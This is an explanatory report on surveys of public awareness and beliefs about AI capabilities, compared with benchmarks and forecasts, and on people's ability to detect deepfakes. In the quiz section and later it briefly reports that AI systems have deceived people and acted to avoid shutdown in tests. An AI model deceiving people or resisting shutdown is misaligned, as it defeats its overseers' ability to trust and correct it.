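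Asking people whether they have heard of particular products is a harder test than asking whether they have heard of AI. For Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), researchers showed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US a list of 13 AI tools. The share who had heard of at least one rose from 78% in 2024 to 90% in 2025. Recognition of ChatGPT, the best-known AI product in the world, ranged from 68% in Argentina to 79% in Denmark. Very few people in any of the six countries had heard of Claude.

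### Use, and why polls disagree about it

AI use has grown along with awareness. Pew found that the share of Americans who had ever used ChatGPT was 18% in July 2023, 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025. In February 2026, 44% said they use it. The 2026 question was stricter because it excluded people who had tried ChatGPT and stopped. Even so, the log-odds of use rose by about 0.49 a year, faster than the log-odds of having heard a lot about AI.

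Other polls show that Americans' use of AI has also risen. NORC (2026), a Chicago research organisation, found that the share who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from roughly half in April 2025 to 38% in November, while the share who used it daily rose from 15% to 21%. Nearly all of that change came before August, so growth in use seems to have paused at about the time Pew's awareness series flattened. *What the polls say about how Americans are using AI* reports that Gallup's figure for daily use at work rose from 4% in mid-2024 to 12% a little over a year later.

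The polls agree much less about levels. Several have asked Americans whether they used AI in the past week. These include the Reuters Institute's survey; Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025); a later poll by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, which Ipsos published as *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026); and a series from the research company SSRS, most recently *AI Usage in America* (2026).

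| Poll | Date | People | Used AI in the past week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | June–July 2025 | About 2,000 | 36% |
| Epoch AI | November–December 2025 | 5,660 | 60% (unweighted) |
| SSRS | February 2026 | 991 | 52% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | 2,021 | 50% |
| SSRS | May 2026 | 1,030 | 65% |

Reported AI use soars, falls and soars again across these surveys, and much of that movement must come from differences in who answered and what they were asked. Ipsos recruits its panel at random from lists of addresses. The Reuters Institute uses an online panel that people choose to join, with quotas to make it resemble the country's population. Its researchers warn that such panels under-represent people who are offline and over-represent the educated and politically active, and that nobody can calculate an ordinary margin of error for them. Epoch AI's 60% is an unweighted figure from an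 online survey. Its pollster then weighted the survey to match registered voters, who aren't the same population as all adults.

The 13-point jump in the SSRS series is harder to dismiss because both months used the same panel. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) gives the May margin of error as 3.6 points, which would put the margin on the change at about five. But three polls that Epoch AI and Ipsos ran in March and April showed a statistically significant upward trend only for Claude, which 3% to 4% of adults used. Use may have grown suddenly in May, or three polls in two months may have been too few to detect the growth. Some of the jump could also come from people starting to count AI features in products they already had.

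Small changes of wording can also make a series' results hard to compare over time. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the first of a planned monthly series that began in October 2026, uses the phrase "past 7 days" where the earlier polls used "past week". Epoch AI cautions that such changes may affect the answers, and some people presumably take "the past week" to mean since Monday.

Changes in the mix of countries also make international figures hard to compare from year to year. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reports that 38% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. The 2026 survey added Australia, Finland and Norway to the six countries covered in 2025, which could account for part of the rise.

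The largest mismatch between surveys is in India. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of AI statistics, includes an online survey of employees in which more than 80% of Indian respondents said they regularly used AI at work. Yet Pew found that fewer than half of Indian adults had heard even a little about AI. Both can be true, because the employee survey left out everyone without a job and, in practice, most people who are rarely online. Online surveys in poorer countries mostly reach people who are better connected than the rest of the population, and the employee survey's researchers found that their Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the country as a whole.

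### Hearing about AI and knowing about it

Even with a perfect sample, these surveys would rely on people's own reports, which can be wrong. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 29% of French respondents said they had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week, though Google had not yet launched its AI summaries in France. Some will have used other search engines, and some probably mistook an ordinary result for AI.

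Hearing more about AI also does not seem to make people feel that they understand it better. Ipsos has asked people in around 30 countries every year since 2022 whether they have a good understanding of what AI is. Well over half say they do, and Stanford HAI describes the level as steady through 2025, while the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI nearly doubled. The comparison is rough because the set of countries changed from year to year. Worry did not rise as Americans heard more, either. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and June 2026.

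Pew's question also doesn't measure how current a person's information is. Someone who read a lot about ChatGPT in early 2023 and nothing since could truthfully say in 2026 that she has heard a lot about AI, even though her information is three years old. To detect this, a survey would need to ask about particular abilities and check her answers against what AI could do on the day she answered.

To catch careless answers, Epoch AI's October 2026 poll included a made-up service in its list of AI products, and Ipsos excluded anyone who claimed to use it. Awareness surveys could also list an invented AI tool among real ones. The share of people who say they have heard of it would give a rough idea of how many of the other answers are guesses. This would not work for asking how much people have heard about AI in general, because no answer to that question is plainly wrong.

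## What people think AI can do, compared with what it can do

Some pollsters ask what people think AI can do, not only how much they have heard about it. In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 American adults whether AI can think better or worse than various people. Of the respondents, 33% said it can think better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. For the average college professor, 30% said better and 29% said worse, and for the average computer programmer, "better" led by two points. The margin of error on these leads is about six points, so Americans were roughly evenly divided on all three comparisons.

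Oddly, the answers hardly changed whether people compared AI with the average person or with a professor. The answers about public figures suggest that this is because many people were rating the person rather than the software. Some 52% of Americans said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% that it thinks better than Joe Biden, and supporters of each party were much readier to rank AI above the other party's members than above their own. There is also no agreed test of "thinking", so nobody can mark these answers right or wrong. Questions about particular kinds of work are easier to check.

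### Beliefs about different kinds of work

In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,122 adults to compare AI with professionals at ten tasks (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). For translating, 42% thought AI was already better, compared with 29% for creating software and 24% for scientific research. On software, another 24% said AI was about equal to professionals, 27% said it was worse and 20% weren't sure.

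The 29% were probably too generous at the time. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of short programming problems, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a single year. The evaluator METR instead measures how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In April 2026, eight months after the poll, the best model's limit was still only an hour and a half, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In May, METR estimated the limit for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. By December, the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The belief was a little too optimistic in August 2025,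 but AI's progress had made it reasonable about sixteen months later.

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reports April 2026 results on whether people think they would do better or worse than a chatbot at picking stocks and predicting the winners of national elections. On stocks, 35% expected to do worse and 16% better, while 36% were unsure. On elections, 25% expected to do worse, 21% better and 24% about the same.

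The forecasting platform Metaculus compares its ten best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the summer of 2025. The gap had nearly closed by the spring of 2026, and that summer it was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. If the fifth of Americans who expected to beat a chatbot at predicting elections had the best systems in mind, most of them were overrating themselves. But an ordinary chatbot that gives a quick answer may be much weaker than a system built for tournaments. On stocks, "about the same" was a good answer, since most professionals can't reliably beat the market either, but only 13% chose it.

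People rate AI highest on facts. In July 2026, 44% said it was better than humans at answering factual questions, and 18% said it was worse. The Decoder reports that AI models now outperform human baselines on PhD-level science questions, so the 18% were wrong unless they were thinking of the confident mistakes chatbots also make.

In YouGov's July poll, creative work was the only area where more respondents thought AI was worse than people (37%) than thought it was better (25%). In the 2025 poll, 20% thought AI already made better visual art than professionals, and 42% thought it made worse art. There is no agreed test of creative quality. Researchers can check whether people can tell AI's pictures from human ones, but that doesn't measure how good the pictures are.

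| Kind of work | What Americans said | What AI had done |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reasoning, including mathematics | 33% better than people, 28% worse (July 2026) | Olympiad gold (July 2025), some of the hardest open problems (from May 2026) |
| Software | 29% better than professionals, 27% worse (August 2025) | 80% success on tasks of 1.5 hours (April 2026) and about 3 hours (May 2026) |
| Forecasting elections | 25% would do worse than a chatbot, 21% better (April 2026) | Best systems level with professionals (spring and summer 2026) |
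| Factual questions | 44% better than people, 18% worse (July 2026) | Above human baselines on PhD-level science (2026) |
| Creative work | 25% better than people, 37% worse (July 2026) | No agreed test |

### A quiz with an answer key

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the survey most like an exam. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, published it. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, 2,000 American adults said, for each ability on a list, whether AI already had it, when it would, or that it never would. The pollsters scored the answers out of 16 and put 24% of people in a high group (12 or more correct), 61% in a moderate group (8 to 11) and 15% in a low group.

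Most people knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly but couldn't run a successful company. Just under half knew that it could deceive people. Even fewer knew that AI systems could act to avoid being shut down, which researchers had shown in tests.

The 61% with moderate scores could include a lot of guesswork. If a person got a point for each ability she correctly sorted into "already can" or everything else, flipping a coin would earn 8 points on average. A coin-flipper would land in the moderate group 56% of the time but in the high group only about 4% of the time, so the 24% with high scores is good evidence that a sizeable minority did know what AI could do.

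High scorers were older than average, with 47% of them aged 55 or over, while 36% of low scorers were under 35. Yet young people have heard much more about AI. Perhaps younger people hurry through online surveys, or perhaps the older people who answer them are unusually well informed. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people who have heard a lot about AI know a lot about it.

An answer key like this one also goes out of date. "Run a successful company" was on the list of things AI couldn't do in 2025. A respondent who wrongly said that autumn that AI could do it might give the same answer a few years later and be right. A pollster repeating the quiz would have to update the key each time, and a falling average score might only mean that AI had improved while people's answers stayed the same.

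### The awareness lag for mathematics

Mathematics is a good subject for measuring the awareness lag, because the dates are unusually clear. They depend on which ability one has in mind:

| Ability | Public demonstration |
|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils | July 2025 |
| Solving some of the hardest open problems | From about mid-May 2026 |
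| Solutions or progress on 372 problems in one release | 6 October 2026 |
| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 | November 2026 |

The May date comes from Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026), which describes the summer as turbulent. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to the news site Retraction Watch.

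Measuring the lag also requires a date by which a given share of adults believed AI had the ability, and that date is much harder to find. The nearest published figure is from YouGov in July 2026, a year after the Olympiad, when 33% said AI was better than humans at "questions that require complex reasoning". This is only a proxy, since people could think that AI beats humans at mathematics but not at reasoning in general, or the reverse. If it is roughly right, more than a quarter of adults but fewer than half believed in the ability within twelve months.

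To get more than these bounds, one has to guess how fast belief grows. Earlier figures offer two speeds. The log-odds of having heard a lot about AI rose by 0.37 a year until mid-2025, and the log-odds of using ChatGPT rose by about 0.49. The log-odds of 33% are −0.71, those of 25% are −1.10 and those of 50% are 0. At the slower speed, belief would therefore take

0.71 / 0.37 = 1.9 years

to climb from 33% to 50%. The same sum run backwards gives the date when it passed 25%.

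| Share of adults | Slower growth (0.37 a year) | Faster growth (0.49 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | June 2025: lag of about minus one month | End of September 2025: lag of about two months |
| 50% | June 2028: lag of 35 months | December 2027: lag of 29 months |

For the same ability and the same poll, the lag is about zero if the threshold is a quarter of adults and well over two years if it is half. YouGov's margin of error could shift all of these dates by up to six months, and the growth rates come from other questions, so the table illustrates how much the choice of share matters and is not a forecast.

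A lag of minus one month is possible because some people believe AI can do something before it can. In August 2025, 24% of Americans already thought AI was better than professionals at scientific research, which it plainly wasn't. When the technology caught up with people who had always thought highly of AI, they became right without learning anything. The lag at a quarter of adults mostly measures how many such people there were. The lag at half is a much better measure of how news travels, because reaching half requires people who used to doubt AI to change their minds.

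There is even less evidence about the harder abilities. On 21 November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans about problems "that the best human mathematicians can't" solve. The wording places the ability in the future, but AI had been solving such problems since the spring, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in the same month as the poll. Someone who had read about the proof would presumably answer yes, but so would someone who had heard nothing and expected AI to gain the ability around 2040, so the question can't be used to measure how far awareness lags behind ability. Bryson Gillette's answer options, which run from "already can" through several ranges of years to "never", would distinguish them.

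The wording is understandable, since people who write poll questions also take time to learn what AI can do. In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette's survey described "Superhuman AI" to respondents as a future technology that would, among other things, solve mathematical problems people had struggled with for centuries. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem posed 167 years earlier, appeared about fourteen months after the survey.

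### Where people overestimate AI

Some Americans underestimate their country's AI models relative to China's. Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June whether the United States or China is more advanced in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). China was chosen by 36%, the United States by 12% and "about equal" by 18%, while 33% weren't sure. Stanford HAI's index, as summarised by The Decoder, put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, with the two countries trading first place since early 2025. The United States also had more of the top models and 23 times as much private investment, while China led in publications, citations and industrial robots. China was therefore a defensible answer for someone thinking of robots, and "about equal" for someone thinking of models, but China was the wrong answer for the most capable models. Chatbot users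 and non-users chose China equally often.

Overtrust, or relying on AI's answers more than their accuracy justifies, is harder to measure. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a late-May poll in which 28% of adults had used a chatbot in the past week for information about a symptom or medicine. About a quarter had acted on an AI answer without checking it elsewhere, as had 58% of the heaviest users. Only 15% said they always check.

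These figures don't show that anybody was wrong to act on an answer. A person who asks how long to boil an egg doesn't need to check a second source, and the poll didn't record whether the answers were correct. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, has the same limitation. People used 66% of AI's outputs unchanged or with minor edits and mostly redid 5% of them, but the workers may have been careless or the outputs may have been good. To measure overtrust, a researcher would need to plant errors in the answers and count how many people acted on them.

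People are much more cautious in what they say about AI's reliability than in how they use it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 76% of Americans said in March 2026 that they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), verification by an AI bot was the least persuasive of twelve signs that information is factual, behind even most people believing it. Some of the people who express this distrust must also be relying on unchecked AI answers about their medicines.

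Some people are also confused about what a chatbot is. In an April survey, YouGov (2026) found that 34% of Americans knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", and 48% weren't sure. Among daily users of AI, 41% knew. The question tests vocabulary, and people can use AI well without knowing the term. But a user who doesn't know that a chatbot composes its answers from patterns it has learned may think it looks each one up, and so have no reason to suspect that a source it cites might not exist.

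### Why beliefs and abilities come apart

One common explanation is that people underrate AI because they judge it by weak models. Free chatbots have often been less capable than paid ones, so people who have only used a free version will underrate the others. YouGov's results are broken down by heavy and light use but not by model, so they can't be used to test this directly. In mathematics, it can't be the main cause, because the model behind OpenAI's October manuscripts was unreleased. People outside the company couldn't try it, even by paying, and could only learn about it from the news.

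In June 2026, mathematicians published a second batch of ten research problems under the name First Proof, to find out how useful AI would be in their own work. The best model solved six or seven. Scientific American's headline was *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), and Gulf News's was *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026). Hardly any reader of either article could have solved even one of the problems, though a C– suggests a mediocre student. Someone who saw only the headlines would have concluded that AI was weak at mathematics, about a month after it had begun solving some of the hardest problems in the field.

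Another explanation is that many people tried AI once, were disappointed and never went back. There are enough occasional users for this to matter. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 31% of Americans had never used AI tools and another 15% used them less than once a month. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of a randomly recruited panel, found in June and July that 21% hadn't used AI in the past month and 20% had used it once or twice. The polls don't include the date when people last seriously tried AI, which would show whose opinions are out of date.

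AI's abilities are also very uneven, which researchers call the "jagged frontier". The Decoder gives the example of a top model that read an analogue clock correctly only 50.1% of the time, in the same year that AI reached near-perfect coding scores. People generalise from what they see, which usually works with a human colleague, because someone who can prove theorems can also tell the time. A person who watches AI misread a clock will naturally doubt that it can prove theorems. Likewise, a person who gets a fluent answer about tax law may trust the next one about drug doses.

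Heavy users think more highly of AI. In July 2026 they were more likely than light users and non-users to say that it answers factual, complex and creative questions better than people do. In Annenberg's February and March survey, 72% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. People who think well of AI are also more likely to use it, so these differences don't show that use gives people a more accurate view of it.

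Answers to the few questions with right answers suggest that people learn little about AI from using it. Daily users were only seven points ahead on the meaning of "LLM". Chatbot users were as likely as non-users to say China was in the lead, though slightly more of them named the United States. Bryson Gillette found that high, moderate and low scorers used AI about equally, except that low scorers were more likely never to have used it. People who called themselves advanced or expert held views on AI policy similar to those of low scorers. Using AI for emails and recipes seems to make people more confident about it without teaching them much about what else it can do.

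### What experts and the public expect

Experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects. The Decoder reports, from a comparison Pew published in 2025, that 73% of American experts view AI's impact on jobs positively, compared with 23% of the public. This gap is poor evidence that the public underrates AI, though people often cite it as proof. Someone can expect AI to be bad for jobs because she thinks it will be good at doing them. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, which suggests that the public has noticed AI's progress.

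Forecasts of particular achievements are a better comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a project that asks 339 experts from industry, universities and policy for predictions every month. LEAP also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, in the 25 years since the prize began. In August and September 2025, the experts put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the public's estimates were similar.

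It happened about fourteen months later. This alone doesn't prove that the forecasters were careless, since events with a one-in-ten chance do happen. Some had also given low figures because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. But other sceptics had argued that such problems need a kind of creativity that current AI lacks, and they were wrong. Shortly before the survey, the president of the Clay Institute, which awards the prize, had said AI was very far from having anything serious to say about the problems. In mathematics, nearly everyone underestimated AI, and the public was no further behind than the experts.

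In software the public is further behind. LEAP asked in April and May 2026 when AI would manage 80% success on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Their forecasts for the end of 2026 were much closer, at 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours. The public's two answers imply that the length of task AI can handle would double about every seven years. It had just doubled with the addition of a single model, which passed the public's end-of-year figure before the survey closed. The public seems to have had a fair idea of what AI could do but not of how quickly it was improving.

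The public's expectations also changed least. LEAP rates technological importance on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Over nine months, the average forecast of AI's level in 2040 rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public, to 7.25.

Yet many people say AI is developing faster than they expected. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 51% of Americans said so, while 38% said it was developing about as fast as they had expected and 8% said more slowly. Women were more likely than men to say "faster" (56% to 45%), but the generations from Gen Z to the baby boomers hardly differed. The poll came two months before the breakthroughs in mathematics. People can notice that AI keeps beating their expectations and still expect too little of it, as the public's 2037 forecast suggests.

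### Behind the times, or rightly unimpressed?

The gap between these beliefs and AI's record can be interpreted in two ways. One is that the public hasn't caught up with what AI can do. Few Americans could see the most impressive results for themselves, headlines portrayed AI's performance as poor, and pollsters were asking about an ability AI already had as if it were still in the future.

The public is sensibly ignoring test scores. A model that scored nearly 100% on SWE-bench Verified was still unreliable on programming tasks longer than an hour and a half. The Decoder reports productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, but weaker or even negative effects on tasks that need more judgement, and in nearly every department fewer than one in ten businesses had adopted AI agents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks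 Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. Most people experience only the slow effects of those abilities, not their fast growth. If people judge AI by what it has changed at their workplace, it is reasonable that they split evenly on whether it thinks better than the average person.

This second interpretation is persuasive for software in 2025 and for creative work now. It fails for mathematics because open problems, unlike benchmarks, had no existing answers for a model to memorise. Many of the proofs can also be checked by computer: the Xena Project, a group that teaches mathematics to computers, has noted that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code for this.

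The idea that people think AI's scores are inflated also doesn't fit the way they answer. Someone who thinks so should say that AI is worse than professionals, but a fifth of Americans said they weren't sure about software, and a third weren't sure about stocks. In Bryson Gillette's quiz, the abilities people most often missed were deceiving humans and resisting shutdown, which no company advertises. Most doubts about AI's programming can't come from experience either, because in April 2026 only 11% of Americans had ever used AI to help them write code.

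## Recognising AI-made media: tests, confidence and warnings

Few people can check an AI's proof of a theorem, but anyone can look at a face on a screen and guess whether it belongs to a real person. Researchers have tested tens of thousands of people this way and can mark every answer right or wrong. The results show whether people who know that AI fakes exist can recognise them.

### How well people do

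Most tests mix real items with deepfakes, meaning AI-made pictures, recordings or videos that pass for real ones, and ask people which is which. If half the items are fake, guessing gives 50%. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers and 86,155 participants, puts average accuracy at 55.5%. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. The researchers searched for papers in 2024, so most of the fakes came from generators that are now old.

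The title is a little harsh, because the range of uncertainty around the average, 49% to 62%, includes some real skill as well as guessing. For audio the range is 38% to 83%, which is too wide to conclude much. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of faces with 13,197 participants, found an accuracy of 56.1%, and concluded that people do better than chance. The two estimates are almost the same despite the different descriptions, and someone who is right 56% of the time isn't much use as a detector.

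Results for newer generators are better, at least for faces. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 adults online. Each person saw faces from only one of five generators, mixed with real photographs, before and after a few minutes of training. Some received general training on the flaws of all five generators, and others learned about the one they were facing. These are the scores for judging one image at a time:

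| Generator | General training, before and after | Training on that generator, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57%, 68% | 58%, 68% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65%, 72% | 65%, 79% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 73%, 77% | 70%, 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88%, 81% | 89%, 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75%, 76% | 82%, 94% |

Untrained people found faces from the two newest generators easiest to spot. The older generators make small mistakes, such as mismatched earrings, while the newer ones tend to make the whole face look too perfect, which people notice without being told to look for it. Many earlier studies used StyleGAN2, so the averages of about 56% partly reflect one generator whose faces are unusually hard to detect.

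A scammer would do better than these figures suggest. Guo and colleagues used unretouched images straight from the generators, whereas a scammer can make fifty and keep the best one. Their participants were also looking for fakes. The GPT-5 images date from 2025, so the test doesn't cover the generators of late 2026.

In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people made 780 judgements about videos and were right 76% of the time. They correctly identified 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes. Accuracy in earlier video studies ranged from 58% to 89%, according to *Is this real?*, which suggests that results depend heavily on the choice of clips.

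The evidence on voices is older. In a 2023 study, *Warning*, listeners misjudged about a quarter of the clips, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand barely helped. When the researchers averaged many listeners' judgements of each clip, the combined score was about as good as the best automatic detectors. That doesn't help someone alone on the phone, and voice cloning has improved since the study.

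AI-written text is hardest to recognise in live conversation. In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a program at the same time, then decides which is human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a version with 284 participants and five-minute conversations. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, but only 36% of the time without that persona.

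The best-known figure for music is that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries failed a blind test with two AI-made tracks and one human one, published in 2025 by the streaming company Deezer and the pollster Ipsos. If passing meant getting all three right, 12.5% would have passed by guessing at random, but only 3% did, so random errors don't explain the result. Most listeners probably assumed that a normal-sounding song was by a person, or said they didn't know. The survey is good evidence that people don't suspect AI music, but it doesn't show that 97% of them can't hear a difference.

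People also judge media by things other than how it looks or sounds. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines replies to a recording, shared on social media in March 2024, in which Sudan's army chief seemed to be talking to a deputy. Investigators found that it was AI-made. Most commenters distrusted it, but only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. Commenters mainly judged it by who had posted it and whether it fitted their politics. Their distrust was correct in this case, but the same habit would lead them to reject a genuine recording that embarrassed their own side.

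### What people think they can do

On 18–21 March 2024 and again on 1–5 April 2026, YouGov asked Americans how often they could tell AI-made media from the real thing. The first results are in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

| Medium | Always or usually, 2024 | Always or usually, 2026 | Never, 2024 | Never, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 28% | 35% | 3% | 10% |
| Voice | 33% | 31% | 3% | 11% |
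| Photo | 30% | 31% | 4% | 10% |
| Text | 27% | 25% | 5% | 12% |
| Music | 23% | 22% | 6% | 12% |

The share saying "never" at least doubled for every medium. The confident share rose clearly only for video, by seven points, with a margin of error on the change of about five. For the other media it changed by no more than two points.

For video, answers shifted towards both ends of the scale. Some people may have learned to spot AI clips, but the evidence that others gave up is weaker than the rise in "never" answers suggests. The share answering "rarely" fell from 16% to 11%, so "rarely" and "never" together rose only from 19% to 21%. Most of the new "never" answers probably came from people who already doubted themselves and now doubt themselves more, though YouGov interviewed different people each time, so nobody can trace who changed their answer. The combined share answering "sometimes"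 or "not sure" fell from 53% to 44%.

More experience of AI video could make people either overconfident or underconfident about spotting it. Someone who scrolls past a dozen obvious AI clips a day keeps seeing evidence that she can spot them, but she usually doesn't find out about the ones that fool her, so her confidence grows regardless of her accuracy. If a friend then tells her that a video she loved was AI-made, she may become underconfident instead.

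People's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants were about equally confident when judging real videos and deepfakes, although they did worse on the deepfakes. *Is this real?* describes similar overconfidence in tests with faces. In a 2026 YouGov poll, 10% of respondents said they could always recognise an AI video, and they are almost certainly wrong.

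People also sound less sure when the question is more concrete. In April 2026 YouGov asked people whether they could tell if a live-action film included an AI-generated character, and 39% said yes, 14% said no and 47% weren't sure.

People who say they can "usually", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never" tell whether a video is AI-made accept that one would fool them at least occasionally. They made up 73% of Americans in 2024 and 76% in 2026. By comparison, only a third thought in 2026 that AI was better than people at complex reasoning. The belief that AI can make media that passes for real has therefore spread much further than beliefs about AI's reasoning ability, and had already done so by early 2024. But the public's confidence in spotting AI videos hardly fell over the two years in which AI video improved the most.

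### Sharper judgement or general suspicion

Learning that fakes exist can make people better at catching them, or it can make them doubt everything. The usual way to separate these is to measure discernment, the share of fakes that a person calls fake minus the share of real items that she calls fake. Suppose a woman judges 100 real clips and 100 fake ones, then hears a news report about deepfakes and takes a similar test. The report might change her answers in either of these ways:

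| | Fakes she calls fake | Real clips she calls fake | Discernment | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 40 | 20 | 20 points | 120 |
| After, with sharper judgement | 60 | 20 | 40 points | 140 |
| After, with more suspicion | 60 | 40 | 20 points | 120 |

A researcher who counted only the fakes she caught would call the report a success in both cases, even though in the second she had only started saying "fake" more often.

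Extra suspicion causes more mistakes outside the laboratory, where fakes are usually a minority. If 50 of the next 1,000 clips a viewer sees are fake, she might believe 30 of the fakes and doubt 190 real clips. If a report then made her more suspicious, she might believe only 20 fakes but doubt 380 real clips. She would be fooled by 10 fewer fakes and wrongly doubt 190 more real clips.

In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people called 72% of deepfakes fake (282 of 390) and 21% of real videos fake (82 of 390), so their discernment, the difference between the two, was 51 points. When real and fake items are equally common, discernment is twice the accuracy minus 100, so the 55.5% accuracy in *As good as chance* gives about 11 points. That paper also puts the chance of catching a deepfake at only 39%, which implies that people would call about 28% of real items fake. This is rough,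 because the 55.5% and 39% come from slightly different sets of results, but it suggests that people in these tests leaned towards believing what they saw.

Before the 2026 American midterm elections, Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worried AI campaign advertisements would lead voters to doubt real material as well as fall for fakes.

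### Warnings and labels

The general warnings used in experiments resemble news coverage because they remind people that deepfakes exist without identifying any. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) describes an older study in which one group read about the harm deepfakes can do and another was offered money for doing well. Neither became more accurate, and overall accuracy was 57.6%. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) reports a British experiment in which people had to find the one deepfake among five videos. Only 21.6% succeeded, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People who saw only real videos were almost as likely to report something odd as those who saw a mixture.

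Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested separately how a general warning affects real and fake videos. Their second experiment had 275 American participants. Most watched an apparent secret recording of a fictional official, John Carter, admitting that he had taken a bribe. Some of them saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a version in which the researchers had swapped the actor's face for another man's. The control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty).

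| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after the deepfake | Guilt rating after the real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's average was −0.29. The general warning lowered the rating by 1.41 points for the deepfake and by 0.69 for the real video. So it sharpened people's judgement somewhat but also made them somewhat more distrustful of the real video, although the difference between the two drops is uncertain because each group had about 40 people.

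The general warning did not measurably change whether people thought the video they had watched was a deepfake. They seem to have treated video in general as weaker evidence. That is a sensible response to learning how easy fakes are to make, but it also means trusting genuine recordings less.

The wider research is less encouraging. According to Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, earlier studies found that general warnings do little or nothing to improve detection and often reduce trust in all content. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes, reports mixed results from attempts to improve people's detection.

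Training works better when it covers the flaws of a specific generator. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, such lessons raised scores on GPT-5's faces from 82% to 94%, while general lessons left them almost unchanged. The general lessons lowered scores on Stable Diffusion's faces, which the researchers attributed to a poor match between the advice and that generator's flaws. The 342 people who came back five months later had kept their gains. But people in ordinary life rarely know which generator a faker has used, and lessons about one generator may be out of date when its successor appears, while general awareness lasts longer.

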